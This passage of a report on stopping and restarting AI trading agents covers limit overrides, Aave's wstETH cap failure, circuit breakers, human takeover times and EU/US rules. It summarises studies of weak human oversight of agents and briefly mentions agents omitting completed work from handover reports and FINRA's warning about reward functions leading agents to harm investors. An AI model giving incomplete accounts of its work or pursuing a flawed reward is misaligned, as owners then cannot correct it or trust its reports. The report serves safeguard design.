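Staff can also defeat a limit by splitting an order. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that in May 2018 Citigroup tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same time to move a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and sent orders for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. Without a matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

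Some overrides are necessary because limits can be wrong. But before anyone lifts a limit, the gateway should show which orders that limit stopped and which other orders depend on them. The gateway can also make every override expire. An expiry date would have returned Citigroup's 15% limit to 5% without anyone having to remember to reset it.

### The safeguard that cut a correct price

Aave is a blockchain lending program like Moonwell. One type of collateral it accepts is wstETH, a token that slowly gains value against ether as it earns rewards. To prevent anyone from inflating its price and borrowing too much against it, Aave caps the exchange rate used to price it:

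cap = stored rate + growth per second × seconds since the stored time

On 10 March 2026, a newly deployed automated program made its first update to this cap. According to the *Post-Mortem* on Aave's governance forum, it was supposed to store the rate from seven days earlier, about 1.2282. But another safeguard limited increases in the stored rate to 3% every three days, so the rate could rise only from 1.1572 to 1.1919. The stored time had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier as planned. The formula then gave a cap of 1.1939, below the true rate of about 1.229.

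The cap, designed to reject prices that were too high, had lowered a correct price by about 2.85%. Some borrowers had borrowed ether against wstETH and kept little spare collateral, because the two prices usually move together. The false drop made their loans eligible for liquidation.

LlamaRisk, a risk firm that Aave partly funds, reports in *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) that 47 liquidations took place in about two minutes, the first in the same block as the update. Liquidators repaid $26.6 million of debt and seized $27.6 million of collateral. LlamaRisk puts the borrowers' losses at $1.03 million. The correct price returned after four hours and eight minutes.

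According to the post-mortem, Aave had no bad debt. The losses fell on 34 accounts, and Aave planned to compensate their owners with recovered funds and treasury money.

A simple comparison of the new cap with the current rate would have exposed the error. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* response argues that a simulation should have caught it before the update took effect. LlamaRisk has an interest in this argument because it also used the incident to ask for the power to co-sign updates. However, Chaos Labs, which ran the program, is adding such a check.

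The cap can also be too high. LlamaRisk has warned that old settings and high assumed growth can leave it so far above the real rate that it doesn't block the price manipulation it is meant to stop.

### When a whole market halts

Exchanges have their own stop mechanisms. In the United States, a stock or fund pauses for five minutes if it can't trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes.

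On 24 August 2015, this mechanism tripped more than a thousand times. Before the market opened, the most heavily traded American stock fund had fallen by over 5% and the main stock index future had fallen to its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes 1,278 halts to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like stocks. That figure is probably the total for all securities, because Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of over 1,000 fund halts, about 85% of all halts that day, and 85% of 1,278 is 1,086.

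Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned. Traders normally close such a gap by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but this is difficult when many of the shares are halted or have no reliable price. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, call the day the first true test of the reforms made after the 2010 flash crash, and say the market worked for most of it. They wrote for BlackRock, which sells many of these funds.

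If an agent had held one of these funds, its price feed could have passed every check. A second feed would have shown the same low price, because the fund was in fact trading that low. Only comparing the price with the value of the fund's holdings would have revealed that it was a bad time to sell.

China introduced a market-wide trading halt for stocks in January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large stocks stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The market fell 7% on both 4 and 7 January. The second fall took only about 14 minutes of active trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016). China suspended the mechanism after four days. A spokesman for the regulator said the mechanism was not the main cause of the fall but did more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market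 Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

Critics blamed a magnet effect, in which traders hurry to act before an approaching halt. Suppose the market is down 6%, trading stops for the day at 7%, and an investor plans to sell this afternoon. The investor sells now rather than risk being unable to sell later. If enough others do the same, their selling pushes the market down to 7% and triggers the halt.

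The events of 7 January fit this account. DW's *China shares trade suspended* reports that investors worried about being unable to sell, and that the market reached the 7% limit only one minute after the 15-minute pause.

But the market had already fallen 5% in about 13 minutes. At that pace, it would have passed 7% about five minutes later, well before the pause ended. A sharp drop on reopening was therefore likely even if nobody was rushing to sell before the second halt. Contrary to the critics, a later study of intraday data from the four days found no magnet effect. Isolating the effect requires comparing falls of similar speed with and without a nearby limit, and two halts in one week provide very little data for that.

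The US market-wide halts, which trigger at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, give another reason for doubt. The market hit the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 but didn't reach 13% on any of them. This doesn't rule out a rush toward the 7% limit, but it suggests that a first halt needn't pull the market to the next one. China's 5% and 7% limits were much closer together, as analysts complained at the time.

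The spacing between limits also matters for an agent's own series of degraded modes. If the limit that triggers smaller orders is too close to the one that triggers a full halt, a single price jump can pass both before the smaller orders have any effect. If a model is told it will lose its authority at a $3,000 loss, it may also have a reason to trade hastily just before that point.

### What a threshold costs

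A tighter limit usually misses fewer dangers but causes more spurious trips. Even a system with voting needs a limit for each sensor. The yearly cost of a limit is

expected cost = rate of spurious trips × cost of each + rate of missed dangers × cost of each

Suppose the firm whose agent holds 8,000 shares at $50 is choosing between limits of 15 and 35 sigma on one-minute price moves. With the heavy tails assumed earlier, the 15-sigma limit trips about 12 times a year and the 35-sigma limit about once. Suppose all these trips are spurious, and the firm also has two real failures a year, such as corrupted prices. Suppose the 15-sigma limit misses 10% of the real failures, the 35-sigma limit misses 40%, and each missed failure costs $20,000.

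If a stop mechanism trips by mistake and only halts the agent, it might cost $200 in missed trades and staff time. If it also sells the shares, selling them and buying them back costs about $3,200.

| Response to a trip | Yearly cost at 15 sigma | Yearly cost at 35 sigma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt only | 12 × $200 + 0.2 × $20,000 = $6,400 | 1 × $200 + 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,200 |
| Sell, then buy back | 12 × $3,200 + 0.2 × $20,000 = $42,400 | 1 × $3,200 + 0.8 × $20,000 = $19,200 |

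The tight limit is better if the agent only halts, but the loose one is better if it sells. The two limits cost the same when a spurious trip costs about $1,090. An inexpensive response, like the freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, therefore allows a tighter limit.

The least certain input is the rate of real failures. If they happen once in five years instead of twice a year, the halt-only costs become $2,800 for the tight limit and $1,800 for the loose one, making the loose limit cheaper. A firm with a new agent has little evidence about which rate is right. The average cost can also understate the danger of a very rare failure that would bankrupt the firm, so hard caps on order size and total position should stay in place regardless of the formula's result.

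### Limits copied from another strategy

Every input in the formula depends on the strategy. Suppose a developer sets an agent to halt whenever its holding falls 3% in a day. For a stock that typically moves 1% a day, this is a three-sigma fall, and with the same heavy tails it happens about twice a year. If the developer copies the rule to a token that typically moves 6% a day, 3% is only half a sigma. The rule trips on about 23% of days, and the owner will probably turn it off.

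Aave's 3% limit on updates was a shared limit of this kind. A follow-up in Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains that it applied to all the assets covered by the cap, including some that grow faster than wstETH. The rate for wstETH normally changes by only 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so a limit of 3%, roughly 40 times a normal week's change, would have let through a badly wrong value. In March, after more than a year without an update, the rate needed a 6.1% correction, and the limit blocked part of it.

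A limit that works for a strategy at one time of day can also be wrong for it at another. Goldman Sachs used much wider price checks before the market opened than during regular trading. The SEC found that checks similar to the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders.

### Trips that someone causes on purpose

A trip can be profitable for someone else if the response is predictable. In general terms,

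profit from causing a trip ≈ quantity traded × price advantage − cost of causing the trip

The liquidators at Aave apparently paid nothing to cause the false price, but about 499 ether, worth roughly $1 million, went to them and to protocol fees. About 382 ether came from the wrong price and the rest from the normal liquidation bonus. Bots were ready because liquidation rules are public and automatic. One reader of the post-mortem asked whether an outsider could force the same error. Chaos Labs attributes the error to its own update and an unusually old setting, which would make it hard to repeat, but anyone who could cause a similar error cheaply would have a strong reason to try.

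The most direct defence is a response that doesn't trade. If the gateway only blocks new positions and cancels orders that would add to existing ones, the quantity in the formula is zero. Aave's emergency response similarly cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to one token, which stopped almost all new borrowing without selling anyone's collateral. ACI and Chaos Labs' *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) proposed restoring the old limits four days after the incident. The cut came too late for the liquidated borrowers, but a gateway can block new positions in the first second.

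Even if the agent makes no trades during a halt, a rival may profit from triggering one when the agent is among the few buyers of a token, because the halt removes a competing buyer. The gateway can require a second source to confirm a price before that price triggers a halt, but a rival who moves the real market price can pass that check.

Leveraged accounts are harder to protect with a pause. Forum users suggested that Aave pause liquidations when the exchange rate drops abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the cap, which sometimes has to sit below the market rate to reject a manipulated price. A pause is also dangerous if the fall is real, since the collateral may soon be worth less than the debt.

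When the backup has to sell, it can use a price limit and vary the timing and size of its orders so that others can't easily trade ahead of it. LlamaRisk recommends asking what would happen if an automated program made the most extreme update its limits allow, and a developer can ask the same about a backup. If the backup may sell 8,000 shares at no more than 1% below a confirmed price of $50, someone who triggers the sale and buys the shares gets a total discount of at most $4,000. Without a price limit, the discount could be almost the shares' full value of $400,000.

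## Can a person take over in time, and when may the agent start again?

A halt usually ends with an alert to a person, who has to work out what went wrong and decide what to do with the account. This takes minutes even for someone at a desk, and some faults lose too much money in that time.

### A time budget for one faulty agent

Suppose an agent gets stuck and alternately buys and sells 1,000 shares of a $50 stock, sending ten orders a minute. Every order passes the gateway's checks on size, price, exposure and rate. If each costs 5 cents a share in fees and market impact, the account loses

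10 × 1,000 × $0.05 = $500 a minute

and reaches a $5,000 loss limit in ten minutes. Suppose also that no software enforces this limit, so everything depends on the owner. The times below are assumptions for an owner at a desk and for one who is out with a phone.

| Stage | What has to happen | At a desk | Out with a phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | A monitor notices the repeated trades | 1 min | 1 min |
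| Alert | The warning reaches the owner's device | 5 s | 30 s |
| Attention | The owner notices it and opens the account | 25 s | 10 min |
| Understanding | The owner works out what the agent is doing | 5 min | 15 min |
| Decision | The owner chooses a response | 1 min | 2 min |
| Action | The owner logs in and carries it out | 30 s | 1.5 min |
| Total | | 8 min | 30 min |
| Loss by then | | $4,000 | $15,000 |

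Understanding the problem takes at least half the time in both cases. An owner who halts the agent before investigating doesn't have to understand the problem or decide what to do first, which cuts the response at a desk to two minutes and the loss to $1,000. Halting first makes sense as long as the halt doesn't sell anything, because a mistaken halt then costs little. With only a phone, halting first still takes 13 minutes, and the loss is $6,500. The gateway therefore has to halt the agent without waiting for the owner, whose half-hour response then affects only the positions still open.

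### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and cockpits, explains why understanding takes so long. An operator who runs a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A person called in by an alarm doesn't have it, and can act quickly only on minimal information. The 15 minutes in the table is the lower end of Bainbridge's range.

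Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that nobody knew how to automate. Operators who rarely act lose their skill, yet they need more of it than usual when they do act, because something has already gone wrong. Watching a screen all day doesn't help much, since even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

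Her paper relies on other people's experiments, but its argument fits trading agents well. It may even understate the problem for retail customers, because the operators she describes had once run their plants by hand, while someone who has only traded through an agent has no earlier skill to rely on.

Bainbridge also objects to graceful degradation in machines. Automation that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control, so "automatic systems should fail obviously". An agent that places smaller and smaller orders as its feeds fail could look like an agent trading normally on a quiet day. The ladder of degraded modes meets this objection only if the gateway announces every change of mode, as Air France 447 also suggests.

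### How quickly drivers take over

Many experiments have measured how long drivers take to resume control from a car that is driving itself. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 of them, almost all in simulators. Takeover time ran from an alert or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

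Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. In a handful of studies, they took over 1.41 seconds faster when the alert included sound than when it was only visual. Drivers also took longer when they were given more time, and the slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

Reviews differ on how much alerts shorten takeover times. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with 64.7% shorter times, while Zhang and colleagues found a difference of only 0.58 seconds.

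An owner can copy the simple lessons, which are to use a loud alert and to practise. The 2.72-second figure doesn't apply to an owner, because a driver is already at the wheel and often only has to brake or steer. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) also warns that the analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well, and that averages hide much slower individuals. A time budget should therefore use one of the slowest responses from practice runs instead of the average.

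### People who supervise AI agents

Recent studies of people supervising AI agents mostly involve programming or office tasks, and the results are discouraging. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

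Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents did not. Immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes. If a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that the caution people learn from an incident can fade quickly.

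Frequent requests for approval seem to make people less attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

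A better display may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people tested a new way of displaying an agent's work. They found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Which actions should wait for approval?

Breeden said in her June speech that regulators probably can't count on a person to check everything an agent does, and that they may need better rules for governance and accountability. One reason, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is that users have to pursue their own goals and oversee the agent at the same time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), by contrast, treats human oversight as a primary safeguard and recommends a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact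 actions. These positions are compatible if high-impact actions are rare.

In one part of the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants spent about 142 seconds each, or 8 seconds per action, and allowed 40% of the unrequested actions. The share falls to 32% if we exclude a harmless call to the airport, which most participants allowed.

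Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They let through even more of the unrequested actions, about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that these rules sent back to them. Only the "never" rules blocked actions without needing anyone's attention, much like a fixed cap on transfers.

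Suppose an agent sends 40 orders a day, two of them large, and its owner takes ten minutes to respond to a request. A $50 stock that typically moves 2% a day moves about 16 cents in those ten minutes.

| Arrangement | Delay | Attention | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every order | 10 minutes on all 40 | 5 minutes a day at 8 seconds each, or 3 hours 20 minutes at 5 minutes each | The owner approves out of habit |
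| Approve large or irreversible actions | 10 minutes on two | 10 minutes a day at 5 minutes each | Small orders can add up to a large loss |
| Respond only after a halt | None until the halt | Almost none on most days, apart from practice | The owner is out of practice when it matters |

Requiring the owner's approval only for large or irreversible actions is usually the best of these options, because the owner has time to check two orders properly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 70.1% reported watching agents more closely when the work was important or risky. But one interviewee described almost abandoning review under deadline pressure, so hard caps must still apply to actions the owner has approved.

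People can also catch things that software misses. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent that revises its own strategy each night. When these revisions needed human approval, people vetoed two of six. People later rejected one of 57 proposals made in chat. Automatic checks vetoed none. The nightly revisions had to wait until morning for approval, which is acceptable for a change of strategy but much too slow for an order that limits a loss. The backup controller's orders to reduce risk should therefore never wait for approval.

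### What to put in the handover message

A good handover message shortens the stage of understanding. Take the account with 400 shares and a $10,000 loan, whose agent halts at 3 p.m. on a Friday. Its owner accepts a 1% chance of losing more than $1,000, and by that test the account is safe until the close but not over the weekend. The message could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
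| What tripped | The model's provider stopped answering at 2:55 p.m. |
| Positions and debts | 400 shares at $50, and a loan of $10,000 |
| Open orders | None, after the backup cancelled an order to buy 50 shares |
| Unknown items | An order to buy 20 shares, sent at 2:54 p.m. without a reply |
| Time left | Safe until 4 p.m., but not until Monday |
| Choices | Sell enough to be safe over the weekend, sell everything, or keep everything |
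| Default | If nobody answers by 3:45 p.m., the backup sells 105 shares, or 125 if the missing order has executed or its status is still unknown |

The owner has 45 minutes to answer, enough even for the 30-minute response in the earlier table. All of this fits on a phone screen, unlike Citigroup's 711 warnings. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) uses a similar design, in which an agent's question comes with set options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time.

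The gateway should write the message from the broker's records, because the language model may be what failed, and models tend to leave out information. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on obstacles they couldn't remove. Kimi K2.5 asked for help in 82.0% of these runs, but only 52.7% of its requests contained enough information to act on, so it produced a useful request in about 43% of runs. Qwen 30B asked in only 19.7% of runs, and 86.9% of its requests contained enough information, so it produced a useful request in about 17% of runs. Agents usually reported what had broken but often omitted what they had already finished. In a brokerage account, that omission could lead the owner to repeat a trade.

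If the model still works, the agent's proposed next steps can go at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including them, clearly labelled as a suggestion, and quoting the original task word for word. The quote helps an owner who set the agent up months ago.

### Conditions for a restart

Before the agent trades again, the gateway should rebuild its record from the broker's and determine what happened to every order whose status is unknown. Someone should also find the cause of the halt. A provider outage is a clear cause and may need no repair. If nobody can explain the halt, the fault is probably still there, and the agent should at most propose trades for a person to approve.

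The protections also need checking, because repairs can switch them off. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that a configuration setting disabled automatic stop-losses and profit-taking from 13 to 25 August, while engineers were moving the system to new infrastructure. The agents' records of their positions would not have shown this. The gateway should therefore confirm that each limit is active before it accepts an order.

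The agent should then resume at a small size. If the stuck agent from the first example could send orders for 100 shares instead of 1,000, it would lose about $50 a minute. An owner who took 30 minutes to respond would lose $1,500 instead of $15,000.

How long the agent should be limited to small orders depends on how rare the fault is. If the fault affects 5% of orders independently, the chance of seeing no faults in n orders is 0.95ⁿ. That is 36% after 20 orders and about 5% after 60, so 20 clean orders are weak evidence that the repair worked. Even 60 clean orders are little evidence about a fault that appears only when a price feed freezes. The gateway could raise the limit in steps, for example to 250, 500 and 1,000 shares, and return it to 100 if any check fails.

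### Why the restart threshold should be lower

Engineers often use hysteresis, which means setting different levels for stopping and restarting, to keep a system from switching back and forth near its limit. A home thermostat, for instance, might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

Suppose the gateway halts an agent when its estimate of the stock's daily volatility rises above 4%. It updates the estimate every ten minutes and gets these readings:

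3.8, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.7, 3.3, 2.9, 2.8, 2.9

With a single threshold at 4%, the agent halts three times and restarts three times. If it may restart only after three readings in a row below 3%, it halts once, at the second reading, and restarts at the last. For the account with 8,000 shares, selling everything and buying it back costs about $3,200. If each halt also sells the position, this stricter restart rule, known as hysteresis, avoids two of those round trips and saves about $6,400. However, the agent is halted for 90 minutes in total instead of 30. The gap between the halt and restart thresholds should be wider than the reading's ordinary fluctuations, but a gap that is too wide keeps an agent that is working properly out of the market for days.

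A loss limit needs a different release condition, namely a reset by a person. Once an account has sold everything, its loss can't shrink, so a rule that waits for that would never let the agent restart. If the account kept its shares, a rebound in their price could end the halt without anyone repairing the agent. In *AllPath*, if the account falls too far below its peak, the agent loses the right to revise its strategy without approval until a person restores that right. The rule never tripped during the reported period, so its performance in a real loss is unknown.

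### Grace periods for everyone else

A restart can also harm other people. On some blockchains, a single operator called a sequencer puts transactions in order. If the sequencer stops, most borrowers can't repay loans or add collateral, while prices elsewhere keep moving. When it starts again, bots can liquidate those borrowers before they can react.

Aave's software for such blockchains can therefore block new loans and most liquidations for a set period after the sequencer restarts. It measures each loan's safety by its health factor:

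health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

Normally, anyone may liquidate a loan whose health factor is below 1. During the grace period, it has to be below 0.95.

Suppose a borrower has $10,000 of collateral, a threshold of 80% and a debt of $7,500, so the health factor is about 1.07. If the collateral loses 8% during the outage, the health factor drops to 0.98. The grace period gives the borrower time to bring it back to 1 by adding $175 of collateral or repaying $140. If the collateral loses 12%, the health factor is 0.94 and liquidators can liquidate at once. The exception limits the risk to lenders, who would otherwise have to wait while badly secured loans got worse.

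A firm that manages customers' accounts could adopt a similar rule. After an outage, it could give customers an hour to answer before the backup makes any sale that isn't urgent. It should also discard the orders its agents prepared before the outage, since they are based on old prices. If many agents depend on the same provider, each should wait a random time before trading again, so that they don't all send orders in the same minute.

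## What do the rules require, and what do today's products provide?

American and European rules require brokers and trading firms to block faulty orders. European firms must also be able to cancel open orders on demand. The rules are much vaguer about positions, and they protect a retail customer's money only indirectly.

### What American brokers must block

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers any broker that trades directly on an exchange or gives customers access to one. The broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that fall outside set bounds on price or size, either individually or combined over a short period. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised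 under this rule.

The broker must keep these limits under its direct and exclusive control, so neither a customer nor the customer's agent can change them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

For an agent's owner, this is like an order gateway that someone else maintains, but the financial limits are meant to restrict the broker's own exposure. Suppose an agent spends all $10,000 in a cash account on shares in a failing company. The customer may lose everything, but the broker has lent nothing, so the purchase can pass every financial check the rule requires. The broker has more reason to intervene in the account with 400 shares and a $10,000 loan, because some of the money at risk is its own.

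The rule also lets the broker set the limits. If a retail broker sends its orders to the exchange through a second firm, that firm's customer is the retail broker. That firm's limit may then cover thousands of accounts together and be far too high to catch one faulty agent. A cryptocurrency wallet like Lobstar Wilde's has no broker, so the rule doesn't require anyone to check its transfers.

### The European kill function

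The EU's requirements for algorithmic trading firms are more detailed. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset, though the firm doesn't need a single button. Withdrawing only a subset lets the firm keep the orders that protect existing positions.

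Article 12 doesn't cover positions, but other articles do indirectly. Under Article 14, a firm's continuity plan must include "alternative arrangements" for managing outstanding orders and positions, and the firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. Articles 16 and 17 mention an orderly withdrawal from the market as a possible response to an alert. None of them specifies whether the firm should hold, hedge or sell, or how quickly. That flexibility is reasonable, but it means a vague plan could satisfy the wording.

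Several other duties in RTS 6 address failures like those in earlier sections:

| Duty under RTS 6 | Failure it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| After a set number of repeated executions, the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on | An agent gets stuck in a loop of trades that each look acceptable |
| Staff may override a block only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, with a check by risk management and a designated person's approval | An employee lifts blocks alone, as at Goldman Sachs |
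| The firm compares its records with those of its brokers and exchanges, in real time if they supply the data in real time | An agent restarts without a correct record of its positions |
| Monitoring software sends an alert within five seconds of the event | A faulty agent loses hundreds of dollars a minute |
| The firm sets limits on assets, orders, positions and trading venues before it deploys an algorithm | An agent trades something nobody tested |

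Trading venues must have a kill function too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in several cases, including when the member asks because it can't delete them itself. This gives a firm a second way to cancel its orders if its own switch fails.

Under RTS 6, firms remain fully responsible for software they buy or outsource, and someone designated by senior management must authorise every substantial update. The authorisation rule is hard to follow when an agent's language model runs on another company's servers, because the provider may change the model without the firm's approval. The firm could insist on a fixed version and treat each new version as a substantial update.

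A private investor isn't an investment firm, so RTS 6 places none of these duties on the owner of a retail agent. But firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market must pass their orders through controls the clients can't alter.

### A halt "in a safe state"

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the central question of what "safely stopped" means. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act's definitions, reproduced with this year's changes in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not include "safe state".

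The phrase does not seem to be mainly about financial loss, because Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A machine that stops moving and no longer endangers anyone fits this aim, but an agent that stops while holding a short position may ruin its owner without endangering anyone's health. The provision also gives a person a way to stop the system, but doesn't require the system to stop itself.

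Most trading agents appear to fall outside the provision. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if Annex III lists its use. The part of Annex III closest to finance covers essential services. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives the four uses in that part as deciding on public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and classifying emergency calls. Buying and selling securities is not among them, although an agent that lends money and scores individual borrowers could be covered.

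The list could grow, and in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission promises to watch for gaps in the part on essential services. But it can add a use without new legislation only if the use belongs to one of eight existing areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. An agent that loses its owner's savings would have difficulty meeting that test. Many member states told the Commission they saw no need to change the list yet.

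The duty to provide a stop procedure doesn't apply yet, even for the uses on the list. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

### Kill switches for a whole market

These rules mostly apply to individual firms, and some supervisors are asking whether a market full of similar agents also needs market-wide safeguards. In her June speech, Breeden said that research could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* covered the idea, but Breeden did not propose a trigger, design or date in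 the speech.

The Bank of England is running experiments in simulated markets with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They want to know which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many agents make the same trade at once. Breeden also suggested studying whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

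Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank rejected this in April and pointed to its simulations and scenario analysis. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said on 1 April that firms were not yet using agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risk could rise rapidly.

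A market-wide stop halts everyone. While it lasts, a leveraged firm can't sell or hedge, and the announcement itself may alarm investors. Blocking only the orders that come from AI agents would leave other buyers active, but exchanges would have to be able to identify those orders. A framework that India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued in February 2025 could help, because it requires algorithmic orders to carry an identifier and exchanges to be able to shut off a particular algorithm.

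In Wang and Saxena's simulations, existing exchange pauses missed the headline crashes, while controls on each agent prevented most of the damage. But many firms may not have such controls. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a compliance software vendor, in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

Other authorities are still asking questions or issuing general guidance. Breeden cites a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI that the Financial Stability Board opened on 10 June. The board coordinates financial regulators internationally and can recommend practices, but it can't impose them.

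Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair a letter with 13 questions in June. Wang and Saxena say the questions concerned herding and correlated decisions by trading agents at registered brokers. Finder adds that the letter asked who is accountable when an agent chooses a trade, and whether the broker's obligations still apply if the agent belongs to a third party. Finder knew of no public reply when it published its review.

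FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned in its 2026 regulatory report that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. It expects firms to supervise such tools under its existing rules, which apply to any technology. Finder notes that FINRA didn't write those rules with customers' own trading agents in mind.

### What retail products offer

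Finder also compared the public disclosures of the five companies that launched trading agents for retail customers this year. In the table, "none listed" means the comparison mentions no such feature, though the product may have one.

| Product | Separate account | Limits the customer can set | Approval or notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robinhood | Yes, with its own funds | None listed | A notification for each trade |
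| Public | None listed | None listed | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi, through Composer | None listed | Trading rules set in advance | None listed |
| Coinbase for Agents | Yes, an isolated sub-account | Capital, permitted assets and trade size | None listed |
| Coinbase Advisor | None listed | None listed | The customer approves every action |
| Webull | None listed; the agent connects to the main account | None listed | None listed |

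A separate account is probably the most useful of these features, because it limits losses whatever the agent does. Suppose someone has $50,000 at a broker and moves $2,000 into an account for the agent. If that account can't borrow or sell short, a faulty agent can lose at most $2,000. An agent connected to the main account instead could reach all $50,000.

A cap on trade size doesn't stop a loop of small trades. With a $100 cap and a 1% cost per trade, an agent that sends ten orders a minute can lose $600 an hour. Approving an agent before it starts doesn't stop a loop either, and a notification arrives only after the trade.

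Disconnecting the agent is the closest thing most customers have to a kill switch. Finder lists it as a feature only for Robinhood, and doesn't state what happens to open orders and positions after a disconnection at any of the five companies. As with any halt, orders left open can still execute, but cancelling them all may remove a stop-loss.

A better default would be to cancel the orders that add risk and keep the ones that reduce it. The broker can do this more reliably than the customer, because it has the current record of orders and positions. The broker should disclose which orders stay open and warn the customer that positions and loans remain.

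### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

All five companies place the risk of trading decisions on the customer, according to Finder. Robinhood's terms state that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Even Coinbase Advisor, which has a legal duty to act in its clients' interests, leaves them fully responsible for their trading.

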